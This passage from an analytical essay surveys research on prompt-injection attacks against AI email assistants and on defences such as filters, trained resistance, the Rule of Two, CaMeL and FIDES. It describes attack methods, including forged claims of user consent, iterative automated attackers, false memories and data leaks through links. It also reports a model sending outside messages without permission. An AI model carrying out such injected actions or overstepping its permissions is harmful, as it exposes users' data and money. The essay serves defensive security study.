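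*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Some were defences against jailbreaks, and the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, looked for attacks in four ways. Three used programs, which adjusted the text using the model's internal calculations, trained a language model to write attacks, or developed new attacks from the best earlier ones. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people. All four methods involve trying a text, looking at the result and trying again.

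| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained resistance | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Checks whether the agent would take the same actions without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

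AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against SecAlign. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have stopped a lot of genuine mail, and adding more filters did not solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and deliberately ignored the resources needed to break it. They had plenty of computing power, and their search program could see the score that a filter gave each attempt. A criminal would normally have neither advantage, but could open an account with the same assistant and practise on it. Human contestants, who had only limited information, beat every defence they faced. On a selection of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, taken together,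 succeeded every time.

### A public competition, and what a low success rate means

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan with help from government institutes and several vendors. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For a share of $40,000, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, mostly from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave the user an answer that did not reveal it.

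Contestants attacked every model successfully, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look weaker when results are counted by scenario, since at least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues regard these success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They did not test attacks that unfold over several exchanges with the agent.

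A rate of 0.5% or 1% is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At a 0.5% success rate, the chance is still 39%.

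In practice, repeated attempts at an attack are not fully independent. When CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts per attack. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, so repeating them helped little.

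To hack many assistants, an attacker needs only one text that works well, which can then be sent to everyone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The competition's low success rates therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to find a good attack. Once found, it could work on more than one assistant in 200, although the mailboxes and requests in a real mass mailing would vary more than the competition's scenarios did.

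A text that beats one model may also work on others. When the researchers reran 44 attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in the way many models follow instructions. This further supports premise 1, that mass hacks are possible, and means that a vendor cannot rely on using a different model from its competitors for protection.

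CAISI points out that buyers, who have few other ways to judge security, can also use comparisons like this one to see which models are riskier. The differences between models are large enough to matter, and a model's general ability did not predict them well.

### Why the newest figures are hard to compare

Developers usually publish security results in the system card or technical report for a new model. To interpret a reported attack success rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the vendor's filters were on, and who ran the test. The tools and instructions given to the model may also have made it easier or harder to attack.

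Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the company's own prompt-injection tests and three sets by Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker called Shade, the competition's scenarios, and a public bug bounty. Outside testing is more convincing than a vendor's word, even if the vendor arranged it. The safety figure in the report's summary, 88.9%, is the share of harmful requests from users that Beam refused or redirected, so it does not measure resistance to prompt injection.

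Outside researchers have also recently measured how often attacks succeed. In *INFUSE*, attacks on models without added defences succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. The models openly refused in at most 1% of cases. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested instructions hidden in compliance documents and found an average success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded considerably more often than the average. None of these figures is for a whole personal assistant with the vendor's safeguards in place.

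The choice of denominator can change a success rate several-fold. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another November benchmark, counts a case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. Some of its cases had three attacks of one kind and up to 15 of other kinds, which gave the larger group more chances to succeed. The paper therefore also compares equal numbers of attacks.

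Benchmarks can also leave out some kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared nine benchmarks by the properties of their attacks, such as whether the text is visible to the user, waits for a condition or changes the assistant's memory. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on visible, readable attacks that come in one piece, take effect immediately and do not persist. Of the possible pairs of properties, 13% appeared in none of the nine. The researchers altered 40 of AgentDojo's office cases to cover other kinds of attack and found some successful attacks that the original cases had missed.

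These gaps matter for personal assistants because the calendar attack on Gemini waited for a condition to be met, and the false-memory attacks changed what the assistant had stored. A vendor could report an attack success rate near zero across thousands of tests without having tested either kind of attack.

### Why a good filter raises so many false alarms

When attacks are rare, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages still produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks 10 million messages, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99 attacks but also flags about 100,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

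Most alarms are false because attacks are rare. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who gets 100 emails a day would have about one blocked or questioned every day, nearly always for no reason. The vendor can raise the threshold to avoid annoying people, but then more attacks get through.

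Published results often hide this problem because half of the test messages are attacks. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter with more than 93% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%. The test set had 25,802 attacks and 25,801 clean messages, so nearly all the alarms were real. On the 10 million messages above, the same filter would raise about 290,000 false alarms. The researchers also aimed for a threshold that would flag roughly half of all messages, which suits their test set but not an ordinary mailbox. The filter also needs a clean version of each suspicious message for comparison, which Maria's mail provider would not have.

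Hashmi and colleagues tested what happens when attackers change their methods. They used data from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people submitted about 460,000 malicious emails to a simulated assistant in two phases. The researchers trained classifiers to predict how far each email would get and scored them with F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. In a random sample of the emails, the classifier that predicted which ones would get past the contest's defences scored 0.821. When the researchers trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, its score fell to 0.457. For predicting which emails would make the assistant use a tool, the score fell from 0.527 to 0.077. A vendor's filter always faces the harder test, because it has to handle attacks its developers have not yet seen.

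In the same study, one version of a filter wrongly flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts that contained suspicious words such as "ignore" or "cancel". After the researchers added similar texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%, and it became only slightly worse at recognising real attacks in another collection. Developers can therefore reduce false alarms once they know what causes them, but a low rate on one set of harmless texts doesn't guarantee a low rate on every user's mail.

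### When an attack looks like a legitimate request

Better training data would not help with an attack that looks exactly like a genuine request. Suppose a supplier writes that Maria has already agreed to let her assistant confirm a delivery. The assistant should probably reply if she has, but not if a thief wrote the email and invented the agreement. The two emails can be identical, so a filter that reads only the email cannot tell them apart.

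Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) turn this into a general argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. In this theory of privacy, whether information should be passed on depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the theory to an assistant's actions in general. An attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by lying about any of these five things, for example by claiming that the user has consented. An assistant that rejects every such claim will also reject the true ones.

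They also prove a simple theorem. Take two situations in which the assistant has exactly the same information. In one the action is right, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearances. Let p be the probability that the assistant acts. It then carries out the attack with probability p, and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These always add up to one:

p + (1 − p) = 1

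If an assistant has no way to tell attacks from honest requests and acts on 20% of them, it carries out 20% of the attacks and refuses 80% of the honest requests. Training cannot bring both error rates below 50%, because they always add up to 100%.

The theorem assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim to have proved this for every assistant, so the "may" in their title matters. If the assistant can check Maria's records, confirm the sender's identity or ask her, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think unverifiable claims will become more common as assistants work with less supervision, which is plausible but is a prediction about how people will use them. The theorem also does not account for one error being worse than the other. If refusing would delay Maria by a minute and obeying could lose her savings, the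 assistant should usually refuse.

To test current defences against this kind of attack, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter did little better than chance at telling them apart. The test is hard for these filters because their developers trained them to recognise more obvious attacks, but an attacker would naturally choose the kind that they miss.

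Trained resistance did not help either. When the user had only asked for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of those without it. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88% and 85%. Most of the unwanted replies therefore came from a tendency to do more than the user had asked, and the false claim raised the reply rates only slightly.

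In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an email assistant running on the same model. After each failure, the attacker received an analysis and wrote a better email, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The original emails had worked in 0.67% of cases, but this method succeeded in 96.7%. Without changes, the best emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier tests of false memories, simple malicious emails had never succeeded against the same Claude model. The success rate against a single model can therefore range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the attack.

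The 96.7% figure includes every case in which the assistant sent any email when the user had asked it only to read. Sending an unwanted acknowledgement is much less serious than sending a bank statement, but both counted as successful attacks. The assistant also had instructions to send replies without asking whenever it thought this was appropriate, so it could not make the most obvious check, which was to ask the user. Clearer limits from the user can help a great deal. In another test, with no attacker, GPT-5.4 sent messages outside the organisation without permission in 34% of cases, and in none when the user said that outside messages needed approval.

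### What a lower success rate is worth

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In December 2025, it said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams and social engineering, in which criminals deceive people. To make attacks harder and more expensive, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker, a language model that learns through trial and error to write malicious texts for the company's Atlas browser agent. The attacker tests each text in a simulation and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve it. OpenAI then uses the successful attacks to train a more resistant agent and improve other safeguards.

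This approach lets the defender use adaptive attacks. OpenAI can see its agent's full reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot, and can search for attacks before criminals find them. The approach also gives the company a reason to keep testing after it has passed the standard benchmarks. But when OpenAI's attacker stops finding new attacks, other people may still be able to find some.

Lower success rates make attackers work longer. In the public competition, attackers needed about 12 attempts on average to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro once and about 200 to beat Claude Opus 4.5. At ten minutes per attempt, that would be two hours of work against Gemini and 33 against Claude. Resistance can also improve quickly from one model to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In LLMail-Inject, only 0.72% of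 the malicious emails achieved everything their writers wanted. Nasr and colleagues, who defeated the filters they tested, still consider them useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

Thirty-three hours of work is probably too much to rob one shopkeeper, so trained resistance may protect Maria quite well from a thief interested only in her. But it is very little for an attack that can be reused on a million people. Automated attackers reduce the work further. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the first email that Claude wrote succeeded 61.4% of the time. Filters and training can therefore make small thefts unprofitable while mass hacks, which a vendor has most reason to fear, remain worthwhile.

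A defender of the vendors can also point out that people fall for fraudulent emails. A stranger might persuade a human bookkeeper to send the same bank statement, and nobody would conclude that Maria should never hire one. No employee is perfect, so it would be unreasonable to expect an assistant to be. A fair comparison would look at how often each makes serious mistakes, and would also count the mistakes that the assistant prevents.

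A million bookkeepers would not all fall for the same fraudulent message at once, because some would be suspicious, some would telephone the supplier, and some would tell their colleagues. A million assistants built on one model have much more similar weaknesses. Many businesses also require a second signature for large payments, which limits the damage even when a bookkeeper believes the fraudster.

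## Defences that limit what a deceived assistant can do

Engineers can assume that malicious text will sometimes deceive the model and build checks into the surrounding software so that a deceived model can do little harm. The attacker's exact wording then matters much less, because the software can stop an attack without recognising it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose assistants built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which restricted assistants would still be useful.

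### Permissions and the Rule of Two

The oldest defence of this kind is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Maria wanted help with her unread mail, but her connector also let the assistant search her old messages and send attachments to strangers. If a narrower connector had let it only read the new messages and save drafts, the thief would have got nothing. Maria's mail service checked only the assistant's credential, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take.

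Separate accounts and spending limits work on the same principle. Maria could give the assistant its own mailbox and forward to it only what it needs, or give it a payment card with a limit that caps her loss at $200. An attack on a million such users could still take $200 million. A limit on quantity would not protect documents, since a thief may need only one.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two further options that some developers offer. Users can grant one-time access to sensitive information, and a "logged out" mode lets an agent work without their credentials. The paper treats a more flexible version, in which the software grants each permission for one task and withdraws it immediately afterwards, as an open research question. Much of an assistant's appeal lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from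 the inbox every day, which need the same permission each time.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

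If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the assistant's actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete Maria's files.

Meta describes three options for an imaginary email assistant. The vendor could let it read only mail from trusted senders, or keep it away from real data, which suits a test environment but not a customer. The vendor could also require a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient, which would have protected Maria's bank statement. An assistant may also switch to a different pair of properties during a session. For example, it could search the web without private data, and get access to the data only after the software has permanently cut off its communication.

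The rule applies to one session at a time, so a false memory planted in one session can still cause a wrong payment in a later one, even if the assistant reads no mail in the later session. A vendor that follows the rule would have to treat the memory as untrustworthy input too. Meta does not claim that the rule is sufficient, and admits that it fits some popular uses badly, such as background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Claude Duet's regular checks of a user's mail are an example.

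### One model to read and another to act

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and pass VAR1 to the quarantined model to summarise. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller show VAR2 to Maria. Malicious instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the model that has access to her files. The quarantined model may pass an answer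 directly to the privileged model only if the controller can check it, for instance by confirming that it is one of five fixed categories.

Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use a spoiled summary to try to deceive Maria directly, for example by asking her to paste scrambled text, which is really her own data, into a stranger's website.

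### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in the two-model design and proposed a system called CaMeL to correct it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user such as Maria asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document.

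In the two-model design, the quarantined model looks up the address in the notes. If an attacker has added a line to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model cannot see the address, so it sends the document to the attacker, even though the assistant has taken exactly the steps Maria wanted.

CaMeL begins by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The model sees only Maria's request at this point. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

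```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The two lines with `ask_reader` call the quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the plan step by step and labels every piece of data. The labels, called capabilities, record where the data came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so CaMeL treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

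Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Suppose the policy allows mail to addresses that Maria trusts, as long as the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If the notes contain Bob's usual address, CaMeL sends the document without asking Maria. If they contain an unknown address, CaMeL can ask her to approve the message.

This stops the attack on the address. It also stops cruder attacks, such as adding a line to the notes to make the assistant send the payroll file as well, because the program has no step for that and the notes cannot add one. But an attacker who can edit the notes may still change the name of the document so that Bob gets the wrong one, if the policy lets him read it. CaMeL also does not check whether a document is accurate. If someone has put a false account number into the price list Bob asked for, CaMeL will still send him the list,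 and he may send a payment to a thief's account.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a less obvious leak from assistants that fix their steps in advance. When a user replies to an attacker's email, the attacker is the correct recipient. Hidden instructions in the email might get the assistant to look up confidential information and include it in the reply in invisible characters. CaMeL could block this, but only if someone has set the labels on the confidential information so that they exclude the attacker.

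CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on its policies. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a similar system, notes that these must be correct and complete for every tool, and an assistant may have thousands of connectors. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved, that users have to write and maintain policies, and that too many requests for approval wear people out. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through, but he called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

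The design may also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so a small model on Maria's own computer could do it. The company running the large model would then see her request but not her mail.

### What the guarantee costs

The DeepMind researchers report that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) report much worse results for CaMeL on 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest equipment. They compared CaMeL with three related defences and their own design, CapLite.

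| Defence | What the assistant's model has to write | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted actions | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A chart of planned actions | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
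| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules then check | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL let through only 20 attacks in 13,935 attempts, but it completed less than half as many tasks as an assistant with no defence. Eight of the small models failed to write a working program in more than 15% of cases, and one model failed 68% of the time because it returned no code. These figures are a poor guide to a vendor's best model, which should write such programs far more reliably. Within one family of models, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest.

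The three defences in the middle of the table fail in a more dangerous way. If the model writes too generous a list of permitted actions, the software permits the attack. Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. It did better in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to keep rewriting attacks after observing which ones succeeded. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all of the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard attack, let through 28%. The two results are compatible, since they come from different models and the quality of a permission list can vary. A vendor would have to test Progent with its own model before trusting it.

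CapLite removes this weakness by deciding all permissions by fixed rules. The model has to plan every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted text. The software then allows such an action only if details like the recipient or the amount appear in the user's own request or the user has confirmed them. Bob's address appears only in the notes, so CapLite would block the action until Maria confirmed it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, no attacks succeeded, including those they had written specifically against their own design. But CapLite does not protect the text of a message, and the results exclude an attack whose only aim was to put a sentence into the assistant's answer.

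The defences also differ in how many tokens they use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the larger GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as an assistant without a defence. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended assistant, so strong protection need not increase a vendor's computing bill. The greater drawback is that the assistant completes fewer tasks.

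### Labels without a complete plan

Many tasks are hard to plan fully in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model decide on one step at a time. Information-flow control means tracking where data came from and blocking actions that would send it where it may not go. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

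When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either of them was. Only people who could read both may read the result. If Maria, Bob and Carla may read an email, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read a price list, then a summary of the two may go to

{Maria, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dan} = {Bob, Carla}

Before the assistant takes an action with consequences, FIDES can check that only trusted data influenced the decision. If the action sends something out, FIDES can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it. A vendor can relax the first check for some details, for example by requiring that the recipient come from a trusted source but letting the text of the message draw on a web search.

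These labels can quickly stop an assistant from working. Once the model has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced its output. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) still lists this kind of tracking as unsolved. To keep the assistant working, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name, as in Willison's design, and the main model can keep using its tools as long as it does not read the variable's contents.

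If the next step depends on the hidden text, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to check her mail for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and one bit is too little to contain an instruction. It then extracts the date and the names in answer to a further question. A stranger can still get a false meeting into Maria's calendar this way, but he could also have done that with an ordinary invitation.

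Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the assistant reads during the task.

| Setting | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
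| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

By the researchers' own count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary assistant without FIDES's checks, and none succeeded with them. The count excludes actions that the policy allowed, such as harmless-looking Slack messages, and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. FIDES can still pass on an empty or false summary if an email contains instructions for the quarantined model to write one.

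The loss of useful work was smallest on office tasks and largest on banking and Slack tasks, where the right steps more often depend on the data. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors in handling the variables. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably lose less.

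### Simpler patterns and newer designs

An assistant with a narrow job doesn't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, from very strict to fairly flexible, with the two-model design and CaMeL among the more flexible ones. In the strictest pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot built this way might offer a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Malicious text in the shop's data cannot affect the chatbot, but the chatbot can do only what its programmers thought of.

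Another pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model. If Maria wants to send this month's invoices to her accountant, each copy looks at one file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still end up among the invoices, but it cannot influence how the assistant treats the other files. This works for tasks that divide neatly into small questions, but many tasks do not. In a third pattern, the software removes the user's original request before the model writes its answer, in case the user has pasted in something malicious.

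Even a short list of permitted commands can be dangerous. An assistant that is only allowed to find and move files could find a confidential one and move it to a public folder. Whoever writes the list has to consider what the commands can do together.

Assistants that operate a screen are harder to restrict because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a trusted model writes the plan before the assistant looks at the screen, with branches for everything that might appear. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use. An attacker could not add new steps but could sometimes steer the assistant onto a different branch by changing what it saw, for example by sending it to a malicious website.

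*Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning first works badly for long interactive tasks. It proposes an agent that explores untrusted material but cannot act, and that can pass only limited information to its partner. *APPA* (2026) addresses the problem that an assistant can do little after it has read untrusted data. Its design has the assistant read the data in a separate branch that can return only answers in a fixed format. In tests on a security benchmark and simulated business tasks, the assistant completed between 64.2% and 91% of its work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. As with the other designs, this result holds for the policies that the researchers wrote.

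Some of the remaining burden is one-off work for vendors. CaMeL generates its program before it receives any tool output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the default descriptions in two benchmarks were inadequate and that missing details had to be added. A vendor could require such descriptions from everyone who submits a connector.

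### Restrictions that vendors have shipped

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a strict setting for ChatGPT, on February 13, 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The setting is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* recommends it for users at higher risk. It disables tools that an attacker could use to get data out, and the model cannot turn them back on, even if it is deceived. gend.co's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, a consultancy's guide, adds that Agent Mode is off and that the assistant can browse only stored copies of web pages. Stored copies are safer because opening one sends nothing to the attacker's website.

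Lockdown Mode protects people by disabling many of the features that make an assistant useful. That is reasonable for someone with dangerous enemies, and OpenAI deserves credit for offering it. But it does not protect Maria, who has no reason to think she is at higher risk and bought the assistant for the features the setting disables. OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk", but it leaves them on and lets the user decide whether to use them.

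Checks on outgoing links, which can carry stolen data, interfere less. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers stop their agents from automatically opening any address that is not already publicly indexed. An address ending in Maria's account number would not be indexed, so the assistant would not open it automatically. This is stricter than approving whole websites, which failed Superhuman when its approved list included the site that hosts Google Forms. In principle, an attacker could still publish ten pages, one for each digit, wait for a search engine to index them, and have the assistant open them in the order of the account number's digits. That would be slow, and a vendor could look for it.

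Some vendors also keep a directory of connectors they have vetted, while letting users add others. Vetting helps only as long as the connector stays the same, so a careful vendor would limit each connector to the permissions the user approved and ask again before an update adds new ones, such as letting a calendar reader send messages.

### Measures that only a vendor or platform can take

Maria can limit what her own assistant does, but she cannot see what is happening to other people's assistants. A vendor can, which makes some defences against mass hacks possible.

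One defence looks for text that copies itself, as a worm must. Cohen and colleagues built a detector called the Virtual Donkey, which raises an alarm if a model's output is too similar to its input. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It also worked on worms with unfamiliar wording and on a second collection of emails.

If 1.5% of harmless messages are flagged, a vendor with 10 million users whose assistants each write 20 emails a day would get 3 million false alarms a day. The vendor could reduce this by acting only when the same passage appears in messages from many unrelated accounts. An attacker could respond by telling each assistant to reword the instructions, though every rewording risks breaking them. Searching for repeated passages also means examining users' private mail, and the Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring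 as an open problem.

Delaying attachments to unfamiliar recipients would give the vendor time to react. In the imaginary mass hack described earlier, an attacker collected 100,000 bank statements in a day, or roughly 4,200 an hour. If the vendor noticed and stopped everything after three hours, about 12,500 statements would already be gone. A two-hour delay would reduce that to the 4,200 or so from the first hour, and a three-hour delay would reduce it to zero. The delay would annoy people with urgent business, but most attachments go to people the user has written to before, so they would not be held back.

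Vendors can also make some actions reversible. An assistant might move files to a bin that empties after 30 days, or place orders that the shop ships the next morning. But a sent document can't be taken back once a thief has read it. A vendor could therefore delay only sending and let the assistant tidy up freely.

During an attack, a vendor could also withdraw an assistant's access to every linked mailbox at once, or cut off a single malicious connector for all users. It can force updates, at least to software on its own servers, but not to copies of OpenClaw that people run on their own computers. Withdrawing access also stops legitimate work, so the vendor has to decide quickly whether an alarm is serious enough to interrupt millions of customers. It would lose business by doing so, which gives it a reason to hesitate even when waiting is worse for its users.

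Vendors could also share what they learn about attacks. Since an attack on one model often works on others, one vendor's discovery could protect its rivals' customers. But sharing it may require the vendor to admit that the attack succeeded. The vendor also pays for the investigation, while its competitors get much of the benefit. This is another externality, and a duty to report incidents would be one way to deal with it.

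### Which tasks survive strict limits

These defences make the assistant less useful, but the loss varies a great deal from one request to the next. The figures for banking and Slack support the criticism that the defences protect the assistant by making it useless.

| Request | What untrusted text can influence | Result under strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Send today's schedule to John | The wording of the message | Works |
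| Summarise my latest emails and send the summary to Carla | The summary | Works, though the summary may be false |
| Send this month's invoices to my accountant | Which files count as invoices | Works, though a stranger can add a file |
| Send Bob the document he asked for | The recipient and the document | Works if Bob's address is known, otherwise needs a question |
| Pay the bill in this file | The amount and the recipient | Needs approval |
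| Deal with anything routine in my mail | Which actions to take | Needs approval for most actions |

Under strict limits, an assistant can still complete a task if the user has already said what to do and to whom. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the assistant to work it out from the content. Strict limits therefore remove the most functionality where the danger is greatest.

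Researchers disagree about how often requests require an assistant to choose its actions based on untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should very rarely depend on such data, so a flexible plan would have few drawbacks. Ma and colleagues say that people typically leave details to the assistant. Vendors' advertising fits the second view better, because it presents assistants as looking after a person's affairs unasked. Neither group measured what real users ask for, although vendors could do so from their records.

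Users could also phrase many open requests more precisely, or the assistant could do this for them. One banking task in Costa and colleagues' tests was to change the password if there had been a suspicious payment. FIDES hid the description of each payment, because a stranger could have written it. The model judged each payment by its amount and date, which came from the bank, and changed the password without reading untrusted text.

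These designs strengthen premise 4 of the self-interest argument, because they let a vendor protect its assistant without having to recognise each new attack, but they make premise 3 harder to defend, because the protected assistant does less than a competitor's.

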